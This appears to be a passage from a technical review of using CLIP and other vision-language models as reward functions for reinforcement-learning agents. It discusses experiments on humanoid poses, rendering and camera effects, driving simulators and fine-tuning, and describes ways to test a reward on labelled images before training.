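Goal-baseline regularization, which discounts image features unrelated to the goal, should in principle help with small differences. Rocamonde and colleagues tried it on the three failed poses with the strength α set to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The agents did about as well at 0.2 as without it, and worse at 0.4 and 0.6.

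They suggest two possible reasons. The correction may help small CLIP models more than the largest one, which they used here, or it may improve the reward too little to change what the agent learns. They could not investigate further because human rating was too expensive.

The baseline sentence may also have contributed. It was "a humanoid robot" for every pose. This works well for kneeling, because the goal sentence adds only the word "kneeling". But "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" adds both standing and the position of the hands. The direction from baseline to goal mixes the two, so an image of a humanoid just standing may already lie far along it. Strong regularization then discards other information about the image while keeping the reward for plain standing.

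The baseline "a humanoid robot standing up" would be a fairer test of the correction because it would isolate the hands better. It might still fail if CLIP's image embeddings contain little information about where the hands are.

### Matching written descriptions to poses

A retrieval test avoids the learning problem because no agent has to reach the pose. For *PoseScript*, Delmas, Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2022) collected about 6,300 written descriptions of human poses taken from motion-capture recordings. Each writer saw a rotatable 3D figure, then three similar figures that the description had to rule out. The descriptions average about 50 words, and a sample of 115 covered about six body parts each.

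Delmas and colleagues tested CLIP by rendering the 3D poses from several viewpoints and using the descriptions to search for the matching images. They measured the share of searches that placed the right pose first, in the top five or in the top ten (recall at 1, 5 and 10). CLIP's mean recall was 1.6%, compared with 45.3% for their own model. If the search covered each of the 1,234 test poses once, random ordering would give about 0.4%, so CLIP did only slightly better than chance.

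CLIP's text encoder cuts off descriptions after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), but this was not the main problem. CLIP's recall stayed below 2% even on the 77% of descriptions that fit within the limit.

The comparison with the specialised model is uneven. That model receives the rotation of every joint instead of an image, and it was trained on 100,000 poses with automatic captions and then on the human descriptions. CLIP had to interpret rendered figures, so their appearance may explain part of its poor result. The test is also harder than most reward tasks, because the model must find the best match among many poses using details such as a slightly bent left knee and a hand beside the right hip.

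CLIP worked on very simple phrases, such as "person sitting" and "the person has their arms raised up". The second is close to one of the prompts that succeeded with the humanoid. "Hands on hips" and "arms crossed" fall between these phrases and the detailed descriptions. The test therefore makes it more plausible that CLIP misses small differences in pose, but it doesn't show exactly which ones.

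Delmas and colleagues also found that CLIP's embeddings of the different descriptions lie closer together than their own model's do. This makes it harder to choose among descriptions, but it matters less for a reward, which uses one fixed sentence.

The rules used to write the automatic captions are based on joint positions and could help explain the arms-crossed failure. For example, the left hand counts as being to the right of the right hand if it is at least 15 centimetres further right, give or take 5 centimetres of deliberate random variation. A simulator already has these positions, so a similar rule could serve as the hand-written reward needed to test whether the body can cross its arms. The rule could also check millions of training steps for moments when the humanoid crossed its arms by chance, which would be impractical for a human rater.

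### Sitting, standing and walking in photographs

CLIP models also confuse some everyday postures in ordinary photographs, where the errors can't come from the simulator or its graphics. *Language as a Label* (Tang and Jacob, 2025) tested image-text models on 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking/running. As in What'sUp, the model chose among captions. There was one caption for each of the three postures, so guessing would give about 33%.

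With captions such as "a photo of a person standing", OpenAI's small ViT-B/32 model reached 71.2% accuracy and the newer MetaCLIP 2 reached 68.8%. Standing caused much of the difficulty. When the choice was only between sitting and walking or running, accuracy rose to 90.7% and 93.8% respectively, more than the better odds of guessing would explain. Someone photographed in mid-step can look a lot like someone standing, just as a humanoid with its hands on its hips does.

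More detailed captions lowered accuracy for ViT-B/32 and MetaCLIP 2. Adding an action cue, such as "a person standing still and upright", reduced it to 52.6% and 55.1%, respectively. Describing the body instead, as in "legs straight and torso vertical", reduced it to 62.8% and 56.5%. SigLIP, a related model with a different training loss, scored between 31% and 37% with all three kinds of caption, so its results show little about the effect of wording.

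The detailed captions are not always more precise. A person walking may also have a vertical torso, and the body descriptions leave out the word "standing", which CLIP probably learned to associate with such pictures. The drop may also come partly from a bias towards one of the three captions. As with What'sUp, such a bias need not harm a reward. The result is a reason to try a short prompt first, but it doesn't prove that a longer one would give a worse reward.

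Mahanta and Bhatia (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Pre-training for Human Activity Recognition in Still Images*, trained a small neural network to predict posture from CLIP's three cosine similarities, using a set of photographs with the same number in each class. The network got only 28% of the test photographs right in one comparison and 36% in another. Tang and Jacob got about 70% simply by choosing the highest score, which suggests that the scores do contain information about posture.

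More likely, the network failed to learn. Its recall averaged one third across the three classes in every run, as it would if the network gave every photograph the same label. CLIP's scores usually differ by small amounts, which may be hard for a network to learn from without rescaling.

Fine-tuning all of CLIP on the photographs raised accuracy to 76%. In a separate test with only standing and sitting poses, a fine-tuned CLIP reached 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both figures are imprecise because the test sets contained only about 29 and 20 photographs.

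### A diffusion model as the reward

A different kind of image model might notice small differences in pose that CLIP misses. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, took their reward from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates images from text. It learned to do this by removing random noise from pictures. Their method, TADPoLe, calculates the reward for each frame as follows:

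1. Add random noise ε₀ to the frame.
2. Have the diffusion model predict the noise without a prompt. Call this prediction p₀.
3. Have it predict the noise again with a prompt such as "a person kneeling". Call this prediction p₁.
4. Compute how much the prompt changed the prediction, and how much more accurate it made it.

The two quantities are

A = ‖p₁ − p₀‖²

B = ‖p₀ − ε₀‖² − ‖p₁ − ε₀‖²

and the reward is symlog(2000A) + symlog(200B), where symlog is a logarithmic function that compresses large values and keeps their sign. Luo and colleagues expect A to be larger when the frame already shows something like the prompt, because the model then has a visible shape to refine. A alone could also be large when the prompt pulls the prediction away from the real frame. B counteracts this, since it is positive only if the prompt makes the prediction more accurate.

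Luo and colleagues used an intermediate range of noise levels. With very little noise, the model can restore the frame without the prompt, so its predictions with and without the prompt are nearly equal. Too much noise hides the pose.

They compared this reward with a CLIP reward based on ViT-bigG-14, the model that Rocamonde and colleagues had used. For plain standing, they could measure performance with the simulator's own reward. Agents trained with the diffusion reward averaged 254 and those trained with the CLIP reward averaged 247, compared with 288 for agents trained directly on the simulator's reward. The difference between the first two averages is smaller than the variation between seeds.

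The other poses had no such measure, so 25 people recruited online watched one video of each policy and judged whether it matched the prompt:

| Prompt | CLIP reward | Diffusion reward |
|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% | 84% |
| "a person kneeling" | 48% | 64% |
| "a dog standing" (with a simulated dog) | 16% | 84% |

The diffusion reward did better on all four prompts, but the difference is large only for the dog, and the evidence for the humanoid is weak. The gap is two raters for the lotus position and four for kneeling. With one video per policy, another training run could easily change the order. Luo and colleagues warn that results can vary between runs because the method draws new random noise at every step.

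Luo and colleagues also trained the humanoid to stand with its hands on its hips. Their pictures show it standing after 1.5 million steps and placing its hands on its hips by 2 million. A reward from an image model has therefore guided an agent to this pose at least once. They report no ratings for the pose and no agent trained on the CLIP reward for the same prompt, so it is unclear whether the diffusion model is better than CLIP at this pose or the set-up made it easier.

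Luo and colleagues used quite a different set-up. They placed the humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated tasks, on green grass under a blue sky. They also used a different learning algorithm, trained for 2 million steps instead of 10 million, and evaluated the last saved policy instead of the one with the highest reward. These differences may explain why policies trained with the same CLIP model had a 100% success rate at kneeling in one study but convinced only 48% of raters in the other.

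The two studies also differ on what counts as kneeling. In the training run that Luo and colleagues illustrate, the humanoid first knelt on all fours and finally on one knee. Many people would accept the final pose as "a person kneeling", but it would not meet Rocamonde and colleagues' criterion, which required both knees on the floor.

A diffusion model might handle poses better than CLIP because it has to reconstruct the whole picture, including the limbs, while CLIP only has to match pictures with captions. But Luo and colleagues note that their diffusion-based reward can focus on the noun in a prompt and neglect the details, in which case the agent may stay still.

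### Video and several viewpoints

A single image can also hide the part of the body that matters. Rocamonde and colleagues trained with one fixed camera, which would barely show crossed arms if it were behind the body. *MVR* addresses this by recording rollouts from four sides and using ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, to score short videos instead of single frames.

Rendering every training step from four sides would be slow, so the method renders one rollout in nine, each time from a randomly chosen side. It then trains a small network, f, that predicts from the robot's joint positions and other state information how well a state fits the task. Training makes f agree with ViCLIP about which of two rollouts is better, and by how much. A second training term keeps the network's internal representation of two rollouts about as similar as ViCLIP's embeddings of their videos. This is meant to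 reduce the effect of the camera angle. The reward for a state s is

r(s) = r_task(s) + w · E[log σ(f(s) − f(s′))]

where r_task is the hand-written task reward, w sets the weight of the visual part, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and E is the average over states s′ from the ten best-scoring sequences so far.

Under the formula in *MVR*, the visual part weakens once the agent's behaviour matches those sequences, although the paper describes it as disappearing. When f(s) equals f(s′), the visual part is about −0.69, and a small improvement in f still raises it half as much as it would for a very poor state. It can therefore still compete with the task reward.

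The experiments used HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks in which a perfect rollout earns 1,000 points. Every method with a visual reward also received the task reward. The average scores over three seeds for the tasks that involve holding a pose were:

| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP reward | With *MVR* | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 | 800 |
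| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 | 861 | 750 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 | 757 | 750 |
| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 | 300 | 800 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 | 96 | 800 |

Adding the CLIP reward raised the scores for standing and simple balancing but lowered the score for sitting considerably. The drop may occur because a humanoid can look as if it is sitting without being on the chair, so the CLIP score and the task reward favour different states. The improvement in simple balancing is uncertain because the scores varied greatly between seeds.

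The comparison may understate CLIP's performance. It used ViT-H-14, a smaller model than the one that worked for Rocamonde and colleagues. In their experiments, training with ViT-H-14 failed to produce even kneeling. To save computing time, the CLIP baseline also learned to approximate the scores from occasional renderings instead of scoring every step.

The best viewpoint depends on the pose. For standing, scores were between 912 and 931 with each of the four single cameras. For the harder sitting task, the two side views gave 659 and 724, compared with 528 from the front and 452 from behind. *MVR* suggests that the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side. Choosing views at random gave 757, but the variation between seeds was larger than the difference between this score and the best single view's.

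The visual score also detected some poor poses that the task reward missed. The task reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if it was leaning on the chair or perched on its edge. In a plot of 20 rollouts, *MVR*'s combined reward was lower for these poses. This suggests that video-based scores can detect differences in how a body sits. However, none of the nine HumanoidBench tasks in the study depends on hand position, and whether more viewpoints would help with crossed arms remains untested.

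### Using joint positions as well as images

Some newer methods use more than an image score to specify the pose. In *GROVE*, a language model writes physical constraints for the task, while an image-text model evaluates whether the motion looks natural and fits the description. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) trains simulated bodies that have muscles. After each round of training, a generative vision-language model describes what is wrong with the movement in a video of the result. A language model uses this feedback to rewrite the reward code.

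This division of work suits poses such as crossed arms, because code can check the position of a hand directly, but the code has to be correct. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write reward functions for their humanoid, none of the 25 raters accepted the kneeling or the splits, and only one accepted the lotus position. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

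*GROVE* also replaces the rendered image with a small network, Pose2CLIP, that converts the agent's pose directly into CLIP-style features. This avoids the computation that rendering requires and the unnatural look of simulated images. But if CLIP gives crossed arms and plain standing nearly the same embedding, Pose2CLIP will too, because it learns to reproduce CLIP's embeddings. The constraints written by the language model will then have to distinguish the two poses.

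## Unrealistic renderings and camera views

CLIP learned from images on the web, and simulator images are often off-distribution, meaning unlike the data it learned from. A simulator may draw a hill as a single curved line, or a robot as smooth capsules on a plain floor. CLIP still scores such images, but the score may have little to do with the task.

Experiments on this problem often change several things at once. Textures and colours affect how much a surface looks like real metal or grass. The camera position affects which parts of the scene are visible and how large they appear. Abstraction is a separate factor, because a red triangle that stands for a person won't look like a person in any colour or from any angle.

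### MountainCar and CartPole

In MountainCar, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must roll back and forth to build up speed. The default graphics show the hill as a line and the car as a small dark shape. Rocamonde and colleagues used the prompt "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and plotted the CLIP score against the car's horizontal position. A plot of the reward against a known property of the state is called a reward landscape.

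With the default graphics, the score peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was poorly shaped, and no agent learned the task. A peak at the flag is enough to make reaching it the best policy, because the car stays there once it arrives and keeps collecting the highest score, but the agent has to reach the flag to discover this. If the valley floor scores 0.25, the lower slopes 0.23 and the flag 0.27, an agent that has never climbed past the lower slopes gets its best score by staying at the bottom.

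Rocamonde and colleagues then added textures to the mountain and the car. With these textures and goal-baseline regularization, the reward landscape became smooth, and at high values of the regularization strength α it resembled the slope of the hill. This shape helps because a reward that follows height also rewards the car for rolling back up the opposite slope, which it has to do to gain speed. Agents reached 100% success for most values of α. Training with the default graphics failed even with regularization.

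They concluded that CLIP rewards are well shaped only if the environment looks realistic enough. Their CartPole result is hard to reconcile with this. CartPole's graphics, a stick on a rectangle that slides along a line, are about as schematic as MountainCar's. Yet the score for the prompt "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" always peaked when the pole was upright. Regularization made little difference to the landscape, and agents again reached 100% for most values of α.

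One explanation is that a drawing only has to be recognisable as what the prompt describes. The pole looks upright even in a simple diagram, but a curved line doesn't look much like a mountain. If so, the textures helped by making the line look like a mountain, not by making the image resemble a photograph. But it could also matter that the pole takes up more of its image than the car does, or that the MountainCar prompt depends on the car's position relative to the peak and the flag, which CLIP judges poorly. Two tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

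### New colours and a new camera for the humanoid

For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues changed the colours of the body and the background, and swapped the camera that moved with the robot for a fixed one angled slightly down at it. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the original colours and camera, 91% with only the new colours, and 100% with both changes.

The new colours clearly helped, although the figure still looked nothing like a photograph of a person or a real robot. They may have worked partly by making the body stand out from the background. The 36% means that the original graphics weakened the reward without making it useless.

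Rocamonde and colleagues describe the camera as less critical than the colours, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't test the new camera with the original colours. Once the colours had raised the rate to 91%, the camera could add at most 9 percentage points, however useful it might have been on its own. If the camera alone had raised the rate from 36% to 90%, either change would have been nearly sufficient. The camera may also matter more for other poses, since they replaced the original partly because it could make some tasks impossible to evaluate.

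### Symbols on a grid

MiniGrid is much more abstract. Its puzzles take place on a small grid seen from above, where the agent is a triangle and a door is a coloured outline. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed et al., 2025) tested a regularized CLIP reward on three of these puzzles to compare it with its own method, in which a language model breaks the task into steps that code can check. The agents trained on the CLIP reward made no progress on any of the three.

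The prompts explained the symbols, as in "The agent (red triangle) has opened the door (color-outlined square)". Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest that CLIP failed because it is weak at spatial reasoning and because the images are so abstract. Either cause could produce the same result, so the test can't distinguish between them.

It can't rule out other causes either. The prompts describe past events, such as moving a ball away from a door and picking up a key, which a single frame may not show. The baseline sentence, normally a neutral description, said that the agent was far from the goal, had no key and had opened no door. It therefore mentioned many of the same objects as the goal sentences and differed from them largely in the word "not". If CLIP's text encoder gives such sentences similar embeddings, the direction between them contains little information about the task.

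The puzzles are also hard to solve by trial and error. In two of the three, agents given a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations made no progress either. An agent could therefore fail because it never came across the solution, even if CLIP gave the solved puzzle the highest score.

Redrawing the same puzzles with realistic keys and doors and comparing the scores would be a fairer test of abstraction. In the CLEVR experiment described earlier, a control using phrases that only listed the objects showed that the computer-generated look was not the obstacle.

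### How much of the image changes

A task may also be hard for CLIP because success changes only a small part of the image. Zhang and colleagues' scores for stages of completion are useful here because all the frames came from one robot simulator, ManiSkill, while the size of the visible change varied by task. The score rose strongly for opening a cabinet drawer and for walking a four-legged robot to a target, which both change the image a lot. It covered a smaller range for inserting a peg and stacking one cube on another, which change very little of the image.

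Only two of Zhang and colleagues' six rollouts had a score that increased at every stage. Three of the six showed the drawer or the walking robot, so the score failed to rise at some step in at least one of those three. They nevertheless describe the scores for the drawer and the walking robot as reliably increasing.

Their formula also favours large changes regardless of the goal, because it penalises resemblance to the first frame. Suppose the similarity to the goal sentence stays at 0.25. The first frame scores 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.125. If the robot's movement lowers the similarity to the first frame to 0.9, the score rises to −0.095, although the frame matches the sentence no better. The results therefore show that large changes affect CLIP's embeddings more than small ones do, but not that CLIP recognises an open drawer.

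Even so, the size of the change helps to make sense of some results that realism does not explain:

| Task | Graphics | What changes on success | Result with the CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Schematic | The angle of a fairly large pole | 100% for most values of α |
| MountainCar | Schematic | The position of a small car | No agent learned it |
| MountainCar | Textured | The position of a small car | 100% for most values of α |
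| Kneeling | Original colours | The whole body | 36% |
| Kneeling | New colours | The whole body | 91% |
| MiniGrid | Schematic | A few grid squares | No progress |

The size of the visible change can't be the whole explanation, because the car in MountainCar moves the same distance with and without textures. The reward's usefulness depends on how much the score changes as the agent approaches the goal, compared with how much it varies for other reasons. A large visible change can make the score respond more to progress, and so can graphics that make the relevant objects recognisable. This would explain why CartPole works without realistic graphics and why a realistic image of a tiny peg may still give a poor reward. It is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied realism and size independently.

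### Objects seen from different sides

The same object can also get different scores from different sides. Voigt, Hombeck and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Paparazzi* by moving a virtual camera around 3D models of cars, aeroplanes, motorbikes, mugs and benches. The camera could take 1,002 positions, spread almost evenly over a sphere. For each object, CLIP scored the images against descriptions of six views: front, back, left, right, top and bottom. The score was the cosine similarity, as in the CLIP reward.

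CLIP's highest-scoring image showed the right view only 4.4% of the time. For a car, the score had several peaks around the sphere, and the pattern for a particular view was hard to distinguish from the pattern for the object's name alone. CLIP recognised the car, but the words about its orientation had little effect on the score. The artificial look of the images can't fully account for this, because Voigt and colleagues found that CLIP also did poorly on 600 real photographs.

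Captions are a more likely cause. When Voigt and colleagues used CLIP to search the web collection LAION-5B for cars seen from below, none of the top three results showed one. Searching with an image of a car's underside instead returned dozens. The collection therefore has such pictures, but their captions may rarely mention the view, just as captions rarely say which object is on the left.

For the prompt "a picture of a car from the front", the five highest-scoring images included views with no clear connection to the description. This matters for reinforcement learning because a robot that turns in front of a fixed camera produces much the same range of views as a camera that circles the robot. The agent may raise its score more by turning to an angle that CLIP scores highly than by doing the task. Adding "seen from the front" to the prompt is unlikely to prevent this if such words don't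 affect CLIP's scores.

Voigt and colleagues used one of the smaller early CLIP models, so their figures may not apply to current ones.

### Street views and bird's-eye views

Driving simulators can render fairly realistic street-level images or views from above. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in CARLA, a simulator with detailed 3D towns, using four rewards based only on CLIP similarity. These included versions of the methods of Baumli and colleagues and Rocamonde and colleagues. By the end of training, the cars averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 km/h, and none completed a test route.

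CARLA looks far more realistic than CartPole, so poor graphics are an unlikely explanation. A still image doesn't show speed, so a parked car can look as safe as a moving one. The rules also favoured standing still. An episode ended when the car crashed or had been nearly stationary for 90 seconds. If every frame earns a positive score, an agent that hasn't yet learned to drive collects more by staying still for 90 seconds than by driving off and crashing after ten. Adding a reward for speed to one of the four methods raised the average speed to 18.1 km/h, but the cars then crashed in 92% of episodes.

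Huang and colleagues gave CLIP a smaller role in their own method. It compares each image with two sentences:

R = ½ · sim(image, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − ½ · sim(image, "two cars have collided with each other on the road")

where sim is the cosine similarity. The method converts R into a target speed, and hand-written terms reward the car for matching that speed, staying in its lane and pointing the right way. These agents completed 93% of the test routes. That is a good result for the combination, but the hand-written terms supply much of what a CLIP reward alone lacks.

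In one example viewed from above, two cars collided, and R fell to −0.14 with the large ViT-bigG-14 model but stayed near −0.02 with the small ViT-B-32. The method treats any value below −0.03 as −0.03, then rescales the range from −0.03 to 0 to run from 0 to 1. The large model's score therefore sets the target speed to zero during the crash. A constant −0.02 would set it to a third of the maximum speed, whether or not there was a crash. This suggests that a large CLIP model can respond to an event seen from above, but the evidence is only one collision.

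*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, uses bird's-eye images for this comparison because they show clearly where everything is and no vehicle hides another. The disadvantage is that such images are probably rarer on the web than street-level pictures. The average speed at collision fell to 1.75 km/h, from 10.09 km/h with the strongest earlier method of this type. But *DriveVLM-RL* also added a generative vision-language model that describes dangers seen by the front camera, so the improvement can't be credited to the bird's-eye view.

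It is unclear which view produced the earlier results. The 2024 paper describes resized camera images as CLIP's input, although its collision example shows the scene from above. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which trains agents with both methods, describes both as computing the CLIP reward from first-person camera images. To find out which view gives the better reward, researchers would need to score the same drives from both views, using the same model and sentences.

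Realistic images can still differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task. *Found-RL* (2026) warns that CLIP's absolute probabilities are noisy and depend heavily on how complex the image is. A crowded junction might therefore score differently from an empty road, even if the car drives equally well in both. *Found-RL* compares descriptions of different driving actions with the same image and bases the reward on the margin between their scores, so that shared effects cancel out, as in the method of Baumli and colleagues.

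Some failures come from the sentences used to score the image rather than from the rendering or camera view. In another example in the 2024 paper, a car left the road and the combined score hardly changed, because both sentences were about collisions and neither mentioned the edge of the road.

### Changing the graphics or the camera

New textures and colours are the easiest repair to justify. They don't change the simulated physics, and they turned failure into success in MountainCar and raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%. But both results come from only one study, and there is no general rule for choosing textures and colours. The MountainCar textures were designed to match the prompt, which may be a better aim than realism. This repair applies only to simulators, since a real robot's camera already produces photographs.

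Describing the existing rendering more exactly in the prompt would take even less work. The MiniGrid prompts did this without success, but they were a poor test of the idea because they also described past events.

There is less direct evidence that moving the camera helps, but it can enlarge small objects in the image, which changing textures can't. The peg in Zhang and colleagues' insertion task is 7 pixels across, and moving the camera to a quarter of the distance would make it about 28. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a CLIP model that divides the image into patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32. That may help, but a 7-pixel peg can still fit inside a single patch.

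A closer camera can cut out the rest of the scene, and a fixed one can end up behind the robot. The best position also varies with the task, as the sitting experiments in *MVR* showed. It makes sense to choose the camera for each task by checking that a person could judge success from the image, since CLIP is unlikely to do so if a person can't.

### Fine-tuning on simulator images

Fine-tuning changes CLIP instead of the images. Voigt and colleagues generated 1,000 training images for every combination of their five kinds of object and six views. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss raised the share of top-ranked images that were correct from 4.4% to 62.2%, and adding two terms to the loss raised it to 81.1%.

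The extra terms also changed the shape of the score, which matters as much as the position of its peak if an agent learns from it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score for a car still had false peaks, and the car's left and right sides remained hard to distinguish. One new term trains the model on hard negatives, which are incorrect views that look similar to the correct one. Used alone, this term separated the views better but made the score change abruptly between them. The other term contrasts the correct view with images from random camera positions, which kept the score more stable far from the six named views. With both terms, the score for the car rose steadily towards the correct view.

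The same approach could be useful for a reward model. The random images could be frames from a robot moving at random, and the hard negatives could be near misses, such as hands on the chest instead of the hips. Without the random frames, a fine-tuned model might give high scores to strange states it never saw in training, and an agent could learn to seek out those states.

With 100 images per view instead of 1,000, the scores for the right views stayed good and the curve was only slightly less smooth. Even with a single image per view, the highest score was in the right region for all six descriptions, but the score rose suddenly instead of gradually. A few labelled images may therefore teach CLIP to recognise the goal without giving the agent much guidance on the way there.

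These tests used new objects of the same five kinds, with similar graphics, so they don't show how well fine-tuning transfers. Kamath and colleagues' fine-tuning on spatial prepositions did not transfer to new kinds of photograph. Poor transfer may matter less for a reward model used only in the simulator that supplied its training images, although the agent can still reach states those images don't cover.

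There is less evidence from trained agents. *CLIP-RLDrive* (2024) adapted CLIP to images of a road junction without traffic lights and rewarded an agent for choosing the action that CLIP recommended. It added this reward to the simulator's own, so its results don't show what the agent could have learned from the adapted CLIP's reward alone.

Getting labels can also be a problem. Voigt and colleagues got theirs automatically because the software records where the camera is. A simulator also records where a cube or a drawer is, but a programmer can usually use that to write the reward directly, without CLIP. For a pose that is hard to define in code, such as the lotus position, a person would have to label the images. Labelling a hundred frames is not much work, but the frames would need to include near misses and failed attempts as well as good examples of the pose.

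## Testing the reward on labelled images before training

CLIP can score a few hundred images in seconds, which is much faster than training an agent. If people have labelled which images show the goal, comparing the scores with the labels can reveal a bad reward before training starts.

Training results also don't separate faults in the reward from faults in the learning algorithm. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that an agent can fail with a good reward because the learning algorithm failed, and can succeed with a bad one. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the fault in the reward appears only when something blocks the way to A and the agent goes to C instead of B.

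Four tests need images but no trained agent. From least to most demanding, they are plotting a reward landscape, scoring contrast pairs, comparing score histograms and computing EPIC distance.

### Reward landscapes

A reward landscape needs no human labels. The programmer picks a variable that the simulator controls, such as the angle of a pole, moves it through its range in small steps, renders each state and plots the score. Fifty images make a usable curve. A pose has no single natural variable, but blending two sets of joint angles creates one:

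θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁

Here θ₀ holds the joint angles of a standing humanoid, θ₁ holds those of a kneeling one, and t runs from 0 to 1. The programmer also has to lower the body as t increases so that it keeps touching the floor.

A useful curve peaks in the right place and also rises towards that peak from the states where the agent starts, by more than the score varies between neighbouring points. The untextured MountainCar curve peaked in roughly the right place, but no agent learned anything from it. Redrawing the curve with the robot turned by 30 degrees gives an idea of how much of its shape comes from the task and how much from the view.

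Frames from a recorded success can be used to test whether the reward rises over time. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this when they scored frames from successful rollouts at known stages. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, object that any score that rises with time passes such a test, whether or not it follows the task. A rollout that loses progress is more informative. In one of their videos, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. They plot the scores of nine recent evaluators, of which five dropped when the shelf fell and two ended higher than before the fall.

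The main limit of a landscape is that it covers only a single line through a very large space of states. A wrong pose that scores higher than the goal won't appear in the landscape unless it lies on that line.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two images that differ only in the property the task depends on, such as a mug on a table and the same mug under it. The score passes if it is higher for the image that matches the task sentence. The CLEVR experiment on spatial phrases used this test. A score that doesn't depend on the property will pass 50% of pairs on average, and between 40% and 60% of 100 independent pairs about 95% of the time. A hundred pairs are therefore enough to distinguish a score that is right three times out of four from guessing, but not one that is right only slightly more than half the time.

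Each pair must differ only in the property being tested, which is easy to get wrong. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 4,000 videos of tasks in a simulated home, in Minecraft and in real rooms, sorted into problem sets, many of which isolate one ability. Some sets vary the object (an apple or a hammer), others its state (an open or a closed drawer) or the action. In one action set, the agent either heats a banana or puts it in a microwave without turning the microwave on. The longest videos show eight actions in sequence. The model scores each video against every description in the set, and the highest-scoring description counts as its answer.

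CLIP did well on objects but much worse on states and actions, and it did better on real videos than on simulated versions of the same tasks. To score a video, Wybitul and colleagues averaged CLIP's embeddings of 32 frames, which discards the frames' order. CLIP still matched many multi-step videos with the right descriptions, because those descriptions usually differed in more than order. When the videos in a set contained the same actions in different orders, CLIP barely beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Without these sets, CLIP would have seemed able to follow sequences, which the averaged embeddings cannot represent.

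Like What'sUp, ViSTa tests whether a model chooses the right description, but Wybitul and colleagues rescaled each description's scores to a common mean and spread to remove any general preference for particular descriptions. They report that rescaling greatly improved the results, so some of the raw errors probably came from this preference, which would not harm a reward.

Liang and colleagues apply the same idea to 1,117 videos of real robots. Their contrasts cover motion without effect (a robot wipes a table but the stain remains), a wrong object or destination, an achievement that the robot later undoes, and a camera view that hides the decisive detail. They had to search for the first three because these are rare in ordinary recordings. They also include a rule that always outputs "progress is rising", whatever the video shows. On videos with wrong objects or destinations, most of the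 evaluators tested with a single camera scored below that rule.

A similar check for a CLIP reward is to replace the task sentence with the neutral sentence "a humanoid robot" and keep the same image pairs. If the share of correctly ranked pairs hardly changes, CLIP scores the correct images higher for some reason other than the words that describe the goal.

For very simple worlds, software can create the contrasting examples. *GridWM-Judge*, a 2026 benchmark for generative vision-language models that judge success, uses a planner and small interventions to generate matched trajectories in MiniGrid.

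### Score histograms

Contrast pairs leave out many of the poses an agent passes through in training, when it also stumbles, twists and falls. A larger set of images from many situations, each labelled as goal or non-goal, shows how well the score separates the two across that variety. Plotting separate histograms of the scores for goal and non-goal images shows how much they overlap. Rocamonde and colleagues drew such histograms for kneeling.

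The upper end of the non-goal histogram matters most, because the agent will seek high scores whether or not they come from completing the task. Liang and colleagues measure how often a failed run reaches the median final score of the completed runs. For single frames, the equivalent measure is the share of non-goal images that score at least as high as the median goal image. Looking at the twenty highest-scoring non-goal images takes a few minutes and may show what the agent would learn to do instead of the task.

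### EPIC distance

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance reduces the comparison to one number between 0 and 1. Gleave and colleagues designed it to measure how much any two reward functions disagree.

Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a long rollout these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. This kind of addition is known as potential shaping, and EPIC distance ignores both it and changes of scale. The computation has three steps:

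1. Choose a distribution of states and a distribution of actions, and let S, S′ and A be independent draws from them.
2. Replace each reward function R with a standardized version, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same standardized version.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ of the two standardized rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

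The distance D is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposed rewards and √0.5, or about 0.71, for uncorrelated rewards.

For a task with a goal state, the true reward is 1 for goal images and 0 for the rest. Both this reward and the CLIP reward depend only on the state the agent reaches, so the expectation in step 2 is the same number for every transition. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, and ρ is simply the correlation between scores and labels. Let p be the share of goal images. The covariance of scores and labels is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two mean scores, and the standard deviation of the labels is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other and by the standard deviation of the scores gives

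ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean goal score − mean non-goal score) / (standard deviation of all scores)

This form comes from the proof in the appendix to Rocamonde and colleagues' paper. The lemma above that proof writes the two means as integrals without dividing each by the share of images in its group, so taken literally it gives a different number.

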